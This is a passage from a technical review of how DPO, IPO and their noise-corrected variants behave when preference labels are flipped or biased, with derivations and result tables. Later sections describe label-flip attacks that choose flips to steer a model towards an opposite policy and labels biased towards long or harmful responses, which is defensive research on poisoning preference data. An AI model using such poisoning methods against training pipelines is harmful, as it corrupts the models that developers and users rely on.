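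*DGPO* (2026) also uses log-sum-exp, and adjusts each response's score according to how consistent the response is with the intended direction of reasoning. mDPO's average gives every response in a group an equal share of the gradient, whereas log-sum-exp gives more to those with higher scores. Three chosen responses with scores of 2, 1 and −1, for example, receive 71%, 26% and 4% of the group's gradient. A poor response in the chosen group therefore does little harm if the model already scores it low, but a good response that the model underrates also has little influence. *SWEPO* instead gives more weight to responses whose reward is far from the average. Like pairing the best response with the worst, this reduces chance errors but strengthens any bias in the scores.

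Li and Song's (2025) method in *Expectation Preference Optimization* is the closest to mDPO. They sample 20 answers to each question, put those with the correct final answer in the chosen group and the rest in the rejected group, and add the dataset's own solution to the chosen group. Their reason for using groups is that wrong answers fail in different ways, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread question, so a single wrong answer is a poor guide to what the model should avoid.

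Li and Song weight each log-ratio by π_ref(y)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, instead of taking a plain average. This weighting is questionable because likely responses already appear more often in the sample, so their probability is counted twice. With exact sampling from the reference model, the result estimates an average under a distribution proportional to π_ref^(1+γ). The weights can also be extremely uneven. If the log-probabilities of two responses differ by 20, their weights differ by a factor of 485 million at γ = 1 and by a factor of 7 at γ = 0.1. Li and Song introduced γ to moderate such differences, and they also cut the responses short, which reduces the differences further.

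The method had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and it beat the other preference losses in all 24. On GSM8K with Llama2-13B, it reached 54.7%, compared with 49.3% for the fine-tuned starting model and 48.5% for both DPO and the DPObatch baseline. The name DPObatch suggests that it trains on several pairs at once. If it does, the number of responses alone cannot explain the gain. But training worked best on GSM8K when it used only about the first 10 to 20 tokens of each response, so truncation may account for part of the difference.

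These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that groups have no advantage with clean labels. Li and Song's labels seem to have been mostly clean, since another model rejected only 3.5% of the responses marked correct with five samples per question and 6% with 50. The discrepancy may come from how each study formed its groups. Li and Song sorted every answer individually, so their groups contained few misplaced responses, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study GPT-4o labelled whole groups that each mixed good and bad responses. Li and Song tested only reasoning tasks, and they say they have not found a suitable way to apply the method where answers are not simply right or wrong.

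*GroupDPO* (2026) compares several group losses. All of them did better than DPO on a single pair, even when that pair was the highest-scoring positive response and the lowest-scoring negative one. Accuracy mostly increased as groups grew from two to eight responses and changed little at 16. The group losses performed about equally well, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less than using more responses. But the single-pair baseline trains on only two responses, so the comparison does not control for the amount of training text. Both *GroupDPO* and Li and Song separate responses into positive and negative ones before training, so neither repeats the test of labels assigned only by source.

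## How DPO and IPO respond to wrong labels

Better sampling and larger groups reduce the number of wrong labels, but some always remain, and the loss determines how they affect the model. A loss is noise-tolerant if random label flips, at any rate η below one half, do not change the model that minimises it. Neither DPO nor IPO is noise-tolerant. With many labels per pair, flips shrink the optimal margins under both losses but leave the better response ahead. Pairs usually have only one label, however, so the model can also memorise the flipped ones, and the two losses then behave very differently.

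### The condition for noise tolerance

Let ℓ(h) be the loss on a correctly labelled pair with margin h. A flip swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of the margin, so if labels flip with probability η, the average loss is (1 − η)ℓ(h) + ηℓ(−h). *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a condition from research on classification, where a loss is called symmetric if ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) equals a constant K for every h. The average loss is then (1 − 2η)ℓ(h) + ηK. When η < 1/2, this is a positive multiple of the clean loss plus a constant, so flips don't change the minimiser.

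For a margin h, the sum ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) grows roughly as β|h| for DPO and equals 2h² + 1/(2τ²) for IPO. Flipped labels therefore penalise large margins under both losses, as they do under any convex loss that is not a straight line.

A drawback of symmetric losses is that they can ignore how strong a preference is. Liang and colleagues use one such loss, σ(−βh), as part of their method. They prove that its minimiser turns every majority preference into a certainty, so a 60:40 pair ends up like a 99:1 pair. This is also why the minimiser doesn't depend on the flip rate.

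### What flips do to the average loss

Under IPO, a correct label pulls the margin towards c = 1/(2τ) and a flipped one pulls it towards −c. Averaging the two losses gives

(1 − η)(h − c)² + η(h + c)² = (h − (1 − 2η)c)² + 4η(1 − η)c².

The last term does not depend on the model, so training on flipped labels is on average equivalent to training on clean labels with a target of (1 − 2η)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the target falls from 5 to 3, the same as raising τ to 0.167. The equation applies to each clean label separately, so it also covers pairs on which sincere raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefer the first response, the best margin without flips is (2p − 1)c, and flips multiply it by 1 − 2η whatever the value of p.

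Wrong labels shrink DPO's margins more for some pairs than for others. DPO's best margin for a pair is (1/β) log(p̃/(1 − p̃)), where p̃ is the share of recorded labels that favour the first response. The table gives the best margins at flip rates of 0 and 0.2, for β = τ = 0.1.

| Sincere preference, p | DPO, clean | DPO, η = 0.2 | Share kept | IPO, clean | IPO, η = 0.2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
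| 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 59% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 48% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 13.5 | 29% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 60% |
| 1 | infinite | 13.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 60% |

DPO and IPO respond differently to wrong labels because their losses have different shapes. On average, flipped labels add ηβh to the DPO loss of a correct label and 4ηch to the IPO loss. Both terms grow linearly with the margin h, so they pull it down with constant strength. IPO's loss is a parabola with the same curvature everywhere, so a given pull always moves its minimum by the same distance. DPO's average loss is nearly flat around its minimum when preferences are strong, so the same pull moves the minimum much further.

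This has a useful side effect when preferences are unanimous. If 20% of a very large number of labels are flipped, no response wins every comparison, so the infinite margin that Azar and colleagues criticised becomes finite.

### Why the better response stays ahead

Liang and colleagues prove that IPO is not noise-tolerant by considering a single pair whose true preference is certain. In their notation, where β stands for τ, the best margin falls from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β) − η/β, which equals the reduced target derived above, (1 − 2η)/(2β). The proof is correct, but it shows only that noise changes the minimiser. The minimiser still favours the better response as long as η is below one half, and the same is true of DPO.

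Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a model's implicit rewards rank all responses to a prompt in the same order as the true rewards, its average true reward is higher than the reference model's. The proof requires that some responses are better than others and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Smaller margins between the implicit rewards still reduce the improvement. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference model and a true preference probability of 1, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives the better response a probability of 0.993 without label flips, 0.95 at η = 0.2 and 0.73 at η = 0.4.

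With three or more responses to a prompt, flips also prevent DPO from fitting every pair at once. Suppose the true rewards are 4, 2 and 0. At η = 0.2, the implicit reward difference that best fits each pair on its own is 0.99 for neighbouring responses and 1.32 for the first and third. But the difference between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 1.97. If the three pairs occur equally often, the best compromise is 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58, which keeps the right order. Liang and colleagues' theorem that DPO reproduces p̃ exactly does not apply here, because it assumes that the model can fit every pair separately.

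### Memorising a single label

The calculations so far average over label flips, as if every pair had many labels. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and a model with billions of parameters can memorise it.

Suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped, that the true preferences are certain, and that the model at first learns only general patterns, which give all pairs the same margin in the correct direction. Correct labels push this margin up and flipped ones push it down, and the two effects balance at the values in the last row of the table, 13.9 for DPO and 3 for IPO. After that, training can lower the loss only by giving pairs different margins, which includes fitting the flipped labels.

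Under DPO, the loss on a flipped pair keeps falling as its margin moves further in the wrong direction, so training keeps pushing the margin that way, but more and more slowly. If gradient descent could adjust the pair's margin independently of other pairs, each tenfold increase in the number of steps would eventually move it by another 2.3/β, or 23 at β = 0.1. Under the same conditions, IPO would move the margin to −5 and stop there.

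Even so, a margin of −5 raises the odds of the worse response by a factor of 148 relative to the reference model. A larger τ reduces this factor, to only 1.6 at τ = 1, but it weakens the effect of correct labels just as much.

Knowing which response is better is not enough for a model to avoid this problem. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an observer who knows the true reward difference d for a pair, sees one label, and has to decide whether it was flipped. An unexpected label may be a sincere minority opinion rather than a flip, so the observer will sometimes be wrong. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 10% for a pair on which 90% of sincere raters agree and 40% for a pair on which 60% do.

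### Labels that the model strongly contradicts

IPO's own weakness is that its gradient weight keeps growing with the distance from the target margin, whereas DPO's levels off at β, twice its value at a margin of zero. A flipped label therefore has a very large effect under IPO once the model has learned that the other response is much better. With β = τ = 0.1, a flipped pair with a margin of −30 in the direction of its label gets 1.9 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero under DPO, and seven times under IPO.

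Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, describe the same contrast using influence functions, which estimate how much the trained model changes when a small share of flipped pairs enters the data. They find that a flipped pair's influence is bounded for DPO and unbounded for IPO. The paper prints the IPO loss with an extra logistic function around the margin, which would make the influence fade for extreme pairs, but influence is indeed unbounded under the actual IPO loss. They also want a stronger property than boundedness, and call a loss redescending if the influence of a flipped label falls to zero as the model becomes surer that the label is wrong. DPO also lacks this property, because it keeps giving such a pair nearly its full weight.

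IPO's unbounded gradient becomes a problem when margins grow too large. In this example, IPO drives margins to values between −5 and 5. At −5, a flipped pair's gradient is only twice that of an untrained pair, which is also the maximum ratio under DPO. Margins are most likely to overshoot this range with long responses, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and a difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over 300 tokens. They can also overshoot in later rounds if a developer keeps the first model as the reference throughout.

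Wrong labels should therefore harm IPO less than DPO when each pair has one label, a moderate number of labels are flipped, and training lasts long enough for the model to memorise them. DPO should do better when some labels contradict the model by very large margins, and it may also do better at high flip rates, since IPO's target shrinks to a fifth of its noise-free value at η = 0.4. A developer who knows η can restore the target by multiplying τ by 1 − 2η, but this also raises the target for flipped labels that the model memorises, from 5 to 25 in this example.

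### Tests with random flips

In 2024, Liang and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on two models (Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B) and three datasets (UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries). They randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 20% or 40% of the training pairs. For the two dialogue datasets, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, it compared 500 of their summaries with the ones that people had chosen. The win rate counts a tie as half a win.

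The table gives the win rate without added flips and the number of percentage points it fell with them.

| Model and dataset | DPO, no added flips | Fall at 20% | Fall at 40% | IPO, no added flips | Fall at 20% | Fall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 4.4 | 7.9 | 88.5% | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 68.7% | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0% | 6.2 | 13.4 | 62.0% | 5.0 | 16.8 |
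| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 4.4 | 6.5 | 59.8% | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 51.1% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 51.8% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2, TL;DR | 56.8% | 14.4 | 21.6 | 54.2% | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Liang and colleagues summarise the results at 20% flipped labels by giving the largest fall for each loss, which was 14.4 points for DPO and 5.0 for IPO. Both falls occurred on TL;DR, but DPO's was with Llama-2, where IPO fell by 3.4 points, and IPO's was with Mistral, where DPO fell by 6.2.

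On average across the six rows, DPO lost 6.0 points with 20% of labels flipped and 10.0 with 40% flipped, compared with 3.2 and 7.3 for IPO. Much of IPO's advantage comes from the last row. Without it, DPO lost 4.3 and 7.6 points on average and IPO lost 3.2 and 8.3, so IPO did slightly better at 20% and slightly worse at 40%. These differences are small for win rates based on 500 or 805 prompts, which have standard errors of about two points when they are near 50%. The 90.6% for DPO is also the published result of another team's model, so the comparison that uses it is not like for like.

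IPO's larger falls at 40% in three of the six rows fit the prediction about its shrinking target. Liang and colleagues chose β on the data without added flips and kept it for the other runs, so they didn't adjust it to offset the shrinkage. But the last row contradicts this explanation. The coefficient of 0.5 they used for summaries gives IPO a target of only 1, which 40% flips reduce to 0.2, yet Llama-2 lost only 2.6 points.

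### Evidence of memorisation under DPO

DPO's fall of 14.4 points, from 56.8% to 42.4%, appears to compare win rates from different epochs (passes through the data). On TL;DR without added flips, Llama-2's win rate was 49.0% after one epoch and 53.6% after two. The 56.8% in the main comparison matches neither, so it presumably comes from the third epoch. The 42.4% for training with 20% flips is the result after one epoch, and by the third the win rate had fallen to 39.2%.

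After one epoch, the flips had caused a loss of 6.6 points. The rest of the 14.4 points seems to come from the additional epochs, which helped only when the labels had no added flips. With 20% flips, longer training hurt Mistral even more, lowering its score from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three. These results are consistent with DPO learning general patterns first and memorising flipped labels later.

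The losses on individual pairs also suggest that models trained with DPO memorise flipped labels. If a model had learned the general pattern without memorising the flips, its losses would be clearly higher on flipped pairs than on the others. Liang and colleagues found that the distributions of DPO losses for the two groups were similar after one epoch of training and closer still after two.

They also prove that a clear separation is hard to guarantee even without memorisation. DPO's loss is higher on a flipped pair than on a correctly labelled one only if the model's preference probabilities are already close to their best values under the noisy labels. With η = 0.3 and two pairs on which 60% of sincere raters agree, the probabilities must be less than four percentage points from those values.

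Liang and colleagues report results by epoch for DPO but not for IPO, so their comparison does not show whether IPO's finite target, its main theoretical advantage, protects it from memorisation.

### How well the models rank new pairs

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study early training, before memorisation has much effect. They analyse how often models trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC rank new pairs correctly. SLiC stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. All margins start at zero, where the three losses have gradients in the same direction. Random label flips at rate η multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2η, which slows learning but does not change what the model learns.

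Their theorem assumes that the model's internal representations of prompts, or embeddings, cluster around two directions, with one answer correct for the first cluster and the other for the second. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly stays close to zero for flip rates η up to nearly one half. The gap between this limit and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of training examples. When the clusters are looser, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as for repeated labels on a single pair.

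The theorem gives all three losses the same error bound, but only for a limited training time that depends on the loss's curvature. When both losses are written as functions of βh, IPO's maximum second derivative is eight times DPO's, so its guaranteed period is one eighth as long at the same β and learning rate. IPO also moves twice as fast at the start, so the guarantee covers about a quarter of the distance it covers for DPO. The shorter period is a limit of the proof and does not mean that IPO gets worse after that point.

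Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions from Anthropic's datasets for measuring behavioural tendencies in language models. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained for two epochs and averaged the accuracy on unseen questions over ten runs. One set concerned willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate), and the other concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The average embeddings of the two kinds of prompt were 18.3 units apart in the first set and 5.1 in the second.

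Under all three losses, accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the set with the greater separation. On the other set, it soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the prompts more clearly and tolerated more flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worse on both counts. The similar curves for the three losses suggest that the choice between DPO and IPO matters less here than how clearly the model separates the two kinds of prompt.

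This result is compatible with the larger differences in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward, so it does not change when margins shrink but keep the same sign. The text that a model writes, however, depends on the size of the margins. The theorem also treats each response as a single token, so it does not cover long responses, for which IPO's gradients could become very large.

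### Tests with biased labels

More recent experiments with randomly flipped labels mostly compare DPO with losses designed for noisy data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO is highly sensitive when up to 30% of labels are flipped in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. Fujisawa and colleagues tested DPO and three corrected versions of it with up to 40% of labels flipped, but they did not test IPO.

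Afzali and colleagues compared DPO with IPO using labels biased towards long or harmful responses, rather than randomly flipped labels. They trained Llama-2-7B for three epochs on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs favoured the longer response. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training. DPO won 36.2% of the comparisons at 30% bias and 35.5% at 50%, while IPO won 45.2% and 43.3%. The standard error of each figure is about four points, so IPO's lead of eight or nine points is at most weak evidence that it performed better. Without a run on unbiased labels, it is also impossible to tell whether IPO tolerated the bias better or simply worked better in this setup.

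Answer length gives little reason to think that IPO resisted the bias. IPO's answers were shorter than DPO's at 30% bias, averaging 372 tokens against 407, but slightly longer at 50%, averaging 426 against 418. In the harmfulness experiments, IPO's answers scored as less harmful than DPO's on a separate reward model at all three biased shares (5%, 10% and 15%), by 0.10 to 0.39 points on scores of about 3.5.

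In theory, neither loss is better than the other at separating biased labels from correct ones. Where a bias reverses the majority of the labels, both losses push the model towards a margin in the wrong direction. IPO's finite target can limit how far the model follows the bias on each pair, but it limits the effect of correct labels in the same way.

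## Losses corrected for a single flip rate

If labels flip at random at a known rate η, a developer can build that rate into the loss. Two versions of DPO do this, and they change the loss in opposite directions. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as slightly less certain, so training stops before the model fits the label completely. Robust DPO (rDPO) strengthens the update from every label to offset the average effect of the flipped ones.

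### cDPO: smoothing the label

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, a common technique in classification. Where DPO treats the chosen response as a certain winner, cDPO treats it as the winner with probability 1 − η:

−(1 − η) log σ(βh) − η log σ(−βh).

Because −log σ(−βh) equals −log σ(βh) + βh, this simplifies to

−log σ(βh) + ηβh.

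The derivative in h is −β(σ(−βh) − η), which is zero at h = log((1 − η)/η)/β. Training therefore stops raising the margin at 2.2/β for η = 0.1, 1.4/β for η = 0.2 and 0.4/β for η = 0.4. Above that value, gradient descent lowers the margin, as it does under IPO.

The stopping point also limits how far a memorised flipped label can move the model, but the limit is loose. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the margin for a memorised flip stops at −22, which multiplies the odds of the worse response by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. IPO's limit at τ = 0.1 is a factor of 148.

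cDPO does not undo the flips. The term it adds, ηβh, is exactly what random flips already add to the average DPO loss of a correct label. Using cDPO on noisy data is therefore like using DPO on data that someone has flipped twice at rate η. Suppose that everyone prefers one response, that a pair has very many labels and that β = 0.1. Flips at a rate of 20% bring DPO's best margin down from infinity to 13.9, and cDPO lowers it further to 7.5. At 40%, DPO's best margin is 4.1 and cDPO's is 0.8.

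Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO differently. They start with the probability of the recorded label under random flips, which gives the loss −log[(1 − η)σ(βh) + ησ(−βh)], and show that cDPO is an upper bound on it. They set both aside because neither equals the clean DPO loss on average. That objection matters less for the first loss than for cDPO, because with many labels per pair and the right η, the first loss is lowest when σ(βh) equals the sincere preference p, so it recovers the right margin.

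### rDPO: cancelling the flips on average

rDPO is the alternative that Chowdhury and colleagues propose. Write ℓ(h) for the DPO loss, −log σ(βh). rDPO replaces it with

ℓ_r(h) = [(1 − η)ℓ(h) − ηℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2η).

To see that this is unbiased, take a correctly ordered pair with margin h. Its recorded label is correct with probability 1 − η and flipped otherwise, so the average loss is

(1 − η)ℓ_r(h) + ηℓ_r(−h) = [(1 − η)² − η²] ℓ(h) / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(h).

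The ℓ(−h) terms cancel, and (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η. The proof does not depend on the form of ℓ, so the same correction works for other losses.

For example, let η = 0.2, β = 0.1 and h = 30. The clean DPO loss is 0.05. rDPO assigns a loss of −0.95 to a correct label and 4.05 to a flipped one, so its average loss over the noisy labels is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, the same as the clean loss. Plain DPO would average 0.65.

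The rDPO loss is correct on average, but its value varies widely from label to label. Its standard deviation is √(η(1 − η)) β|h|/(1 − 2η), which is 2.0 in this example and 7.3 at η = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance of the loss without its denominator. Removing the denominator leaves the minimiser unchanged, but the resulting bound does not show how quickly the standard deviation grows relative to the signal as η approaches one half.

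Removing the average effect of flips also makes the best margin on a unanimous pair infinite again.

### What each loss does to a fitted and a contradicted pair

The same simplification as before turns rDPO into

−log σ(βh) − (η/(1 − 2η)) βh.

Both corrections thus add a linear term to the DPO loss, with a positive slope for cDPO and a negative slope for rDPO. cDPO subtracts ηβ from every pair's gradient weight, and rDPO adds ηβ/(1 − 2η). The table shows the weights for η = 0.2 and β = 0.1, where a positive weight raises the margin in the direction of the label.

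| Pair | h | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted: the model agrees with the label | 30 | 0.005 | −0.015 | 0.038 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| Contradicted: the model disagrees with the label | −30 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.129 |

If the contradicted pair is flipped, as it may well be, rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO or cDPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, rDPO still moves the model in the right direction on average, and faster than DPO. At the start of a round, when every margin is zero, the three gradients differ only by a constant factor. cDPO's gradient is 1 − 2η times DPO's, and rDPO's is 1/(1 − 2η) times DPO's. Switching between the losses therefore has the same effect as changing the learning rate until the margins grow.

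The main problem with rDPO is that it gives too much weight to pairs the model has already fitted. DPO's weight fades to zero as the model fits a label, but rDPO's never falls below ηβ/(1 − 2η), which is β/3 at η = 0.2 and 2β at η = 0.4. At η = 0.4, every pair has a weight between 2β and 3β, so the pairs the model has learned get at least two-thirds as much weight as the pairs it gets wrong. This is close to the unweighted version of DPO that, according to Rafailov and colleagues, can make a model degenerate.

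The loss also has no lower bound, because the term −(η/(1 − 2η))βh keeps falling as h grows. This is harmless as long as the model gives similar pairs similar margins. In the example above, one flipped label with a loss of 4.05 offsets four correct ones at −0.95, and raising the shared margin increases the loss on the flipped label. A model that memorises the flipped label avoids this trade-off and can drive all five losses towards minus infinity by increasing the margin in the direction of each label. A memorised margin grows in proportion to the number of steps under rDPO, but only with the logarithm of that number under DPO. At a margin of 60, with the settings in the table, the gradient with respect to the margin is still about 136 times as large under rDPO as under DPO.

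### The error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the rDPO loss falls short of the best policy's average reward by an amount of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2η),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of parameters. To reach a given accuracy, rDPO then needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO would need clean ones, the same factor as for repeated labels on one pair. Setting η = 0 gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which they describe as the first of its kind.

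The result assumes that sincere labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that flips are independent with a known rate. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d fixed features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Finally, the reference model must have good coverage, so that its responses vary along every combination of features. If two features always appear together in the data, it is impossible to tell which of them people like, however many labels there are.

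The parameters are also bounded, which rules out the runaway margins described above. The constants can still be large, because the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy can produce. This slope is 0.25 at an implicit reward difference of zero and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so allowing differences of up to 5 makes the bound about 38 times weaker. For neural networks in general, the bound on the parameters contains a term that more data does not remove. If d counted every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 60,000 pairs, √(d/n) would be about 340, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

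The theorem compares rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean ones. It does not show that rDPO beats DPO on the same noisy data. It also applies to the exact minimiser of the loss, whereas Im and Li analyse early training.

### The same correction applied to IPO

Chowdhury and colleagues note that their method extends to IPO but do not work out the result. With c = 1/(2τ), the corrected loss is

[(1 − η)(h − c)² − η(h + c)²] / (1 − 2η) = (h − c/(1 − 2η))² + a constant.

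The correction only divides IPO's target by 1 − 2η, which is the same as multiplying τ by 1 − 2η. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the target rises from 5 to 8.3. A developer who tunes τ is therefore already searching over corrected versions of IPO. Label smoothing instead lowers the target, multiplying it by 1 − 2η.

The corrected IPO loss still has a minimum on every pair, because the correction adds a linear term to a quadratic, which only moves the minimum. If the model memorises a flipped pair, the margin settles at −8.3 rather than −5, but it does not decrease without bound as it does under rDPO.

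### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, which gave six pairs, and a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so that the clean labels were unambiguous, and then flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. The same classifier scored the results.

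| Training | Mean sentiment score after 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

cDPO's low score is what one would expect from a loss that shrinks margins a second time. rDPO matched training on clean labels, but the setting suited it. The flips were random, and 1,000 steps of 16 pairs amount to only 1.6 passes through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise individual labels. The score also measures nothing except positive sentiment, which means that it would not penalise a model for drifting far from the reference and repeating the same praise.

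Policies trained with PPO on separate reward models scored 0.78 when the reward model used the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing therefore helped a reward model even though it hurt DPO.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF with its existing labels, whose error rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO with η from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They compared the three losses by how much each improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge, the improvement was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large, at 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%.

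The comparison slightly favours rDPO, because η was chosen using rDPO's results and the same value was then used for cDPO. Raising η in rDPO also enlarges the gradient and keeps the model training on pairs it has already fitted. Either effect could help even with clean labels, so the best value of 0.1 does not imply that 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Flips that are not random

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai tested rDPO in conditions close to those of the theorem. They flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from SHP, gave rDPO the true flip rate and trained a log-linear policy with 384 features. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so lower is better.

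| Which labels they flipped | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| The 30% of pairs whose responses differ most | 0.155 | 0.304 |
| 30% chosen to steer the model towards an opposite policy | 0.289 | 1.079 |

rDPO removed three quarters of the damage from random flips but made the damage from the other two kinds much worse, although the rate was correct in every case. A short calculation explains why. Take one trait in which the better responses exceed the worse ones overall, and let s be the share of that total difference that lies in flipped pairs. Flips then shift DPO's gradient for this trait by an amount proportional to s. rDPO tries to cancel the shift with its constant extra push, which points towards whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones in the recorded labels. The remaining error is proportional to (s − η)/(1 − 2η). If the flips are random,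 s equals η and the error is zero. At η = 0.3, an s of 0.4 leaves rDPO with an error of 0.25 against DPO's 0.4, but an s of 0.6 leaves it with 0.75 against 0.6. Once s exceeds one half, the recorded labels point the wrong way overall and the extra push follows them.

An attacker might choose flips this way, but biased labels can have a similar effect. Afzali and colleagues tested rDPO, cDPO and their own method, Content-Aware Noise-Resilient Preference Optimization (CNRPO), on labels biased towards long or harmful responses. Win rates are against the model before preference training, and length is in tokens.

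| Loss | Win rate, 30% length bias | Average length | Win rate, 50% length bias | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

rDPO wrote the longest answers, as its extra push towards the recorded labels would predict. Yet it also had the highest win rate, and its lead of more than 20 points over DPO is too large to be chance with 150 prompts. GPT-4 judged the answers and may itself favour long ones, though length can't be the whole explanation, since CNRPO wrote the shortest answers and still beat DPO. As with IPO's lead in the same study, the lack of a run on unbiased labels leaves the cause unclear.

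The results for harmful responses are less favourable. As the share of biased pairs rose from 5% to 15%, rDPO's harmfulness score worsened from 3.38 to 3.96, while DPO's went from 3.51 to 3.67. cDPO's score improved from 3.76 to 3.28 as the labels got worse, which suggests that random variation between runs explains part of these differences. When Afzali and colleagues mixed both biases in one dataset, all four standard losses scored between 2.49 and 2.62, and rDPO again produced the longest answers.

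CNRPO doesn't require an error rate. It first trains the model on a small dataset for each bias, with a special marker added to the prompt, so that the model shows the bias only when the marker is present. During the main training, it computes this model's log-probability ratio between the chosen and rejected responses with the marker present, and adds a multiple of that ratio to the quantity inside the logistic function. If the bias alone would explain a label, that quantity is large and the pair gets little weight. For example, an added term of 2 cuts a weight of 0.5 to 0.12. If the label goes against the bias, the added term is negative, and a term of −2 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.88. CNRPO's harmfulness scores, between 2.54 and 2.94, were the lowest at every level of bias. The developer must know which biases to look for.

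*CompassDPO* reports that even when labels are flipped at random, cDPO and rDPO slow the decline in performance on safety data but don't prevent it, and performance still drops noticeably as the share of flipped labels approaches 30%.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Afzali and colleagues argue that developers rarely know such rates in advance. Published guidance varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an η between 0.05 and 0.2 to cover most real annotation noise, whereas Liang and colleagues cite noise levels of 20–40%, a range that includes honest disagreement.

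If a share p̃ of the recorded labels favour the first response and the developer assumes a flip rate of η′, rDPO fits a preference of (p̃ − η′)/(1 − 2η′). The table shows how a wrong guess at the flip rate changes the margin that minimises the loss when the true rate is 0.1 and β = 0.1. The correct margin is 4.1 for pairs on which 60% of sincere raters agree and 22.0 for pairs on which 90% agree.

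| Assumed rate, η′ | rDPO, 60% agree | rDPO, 90% agree | cDPO, 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 3.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | infinite | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | infinite | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 22.0 | infinite | 2.6 |

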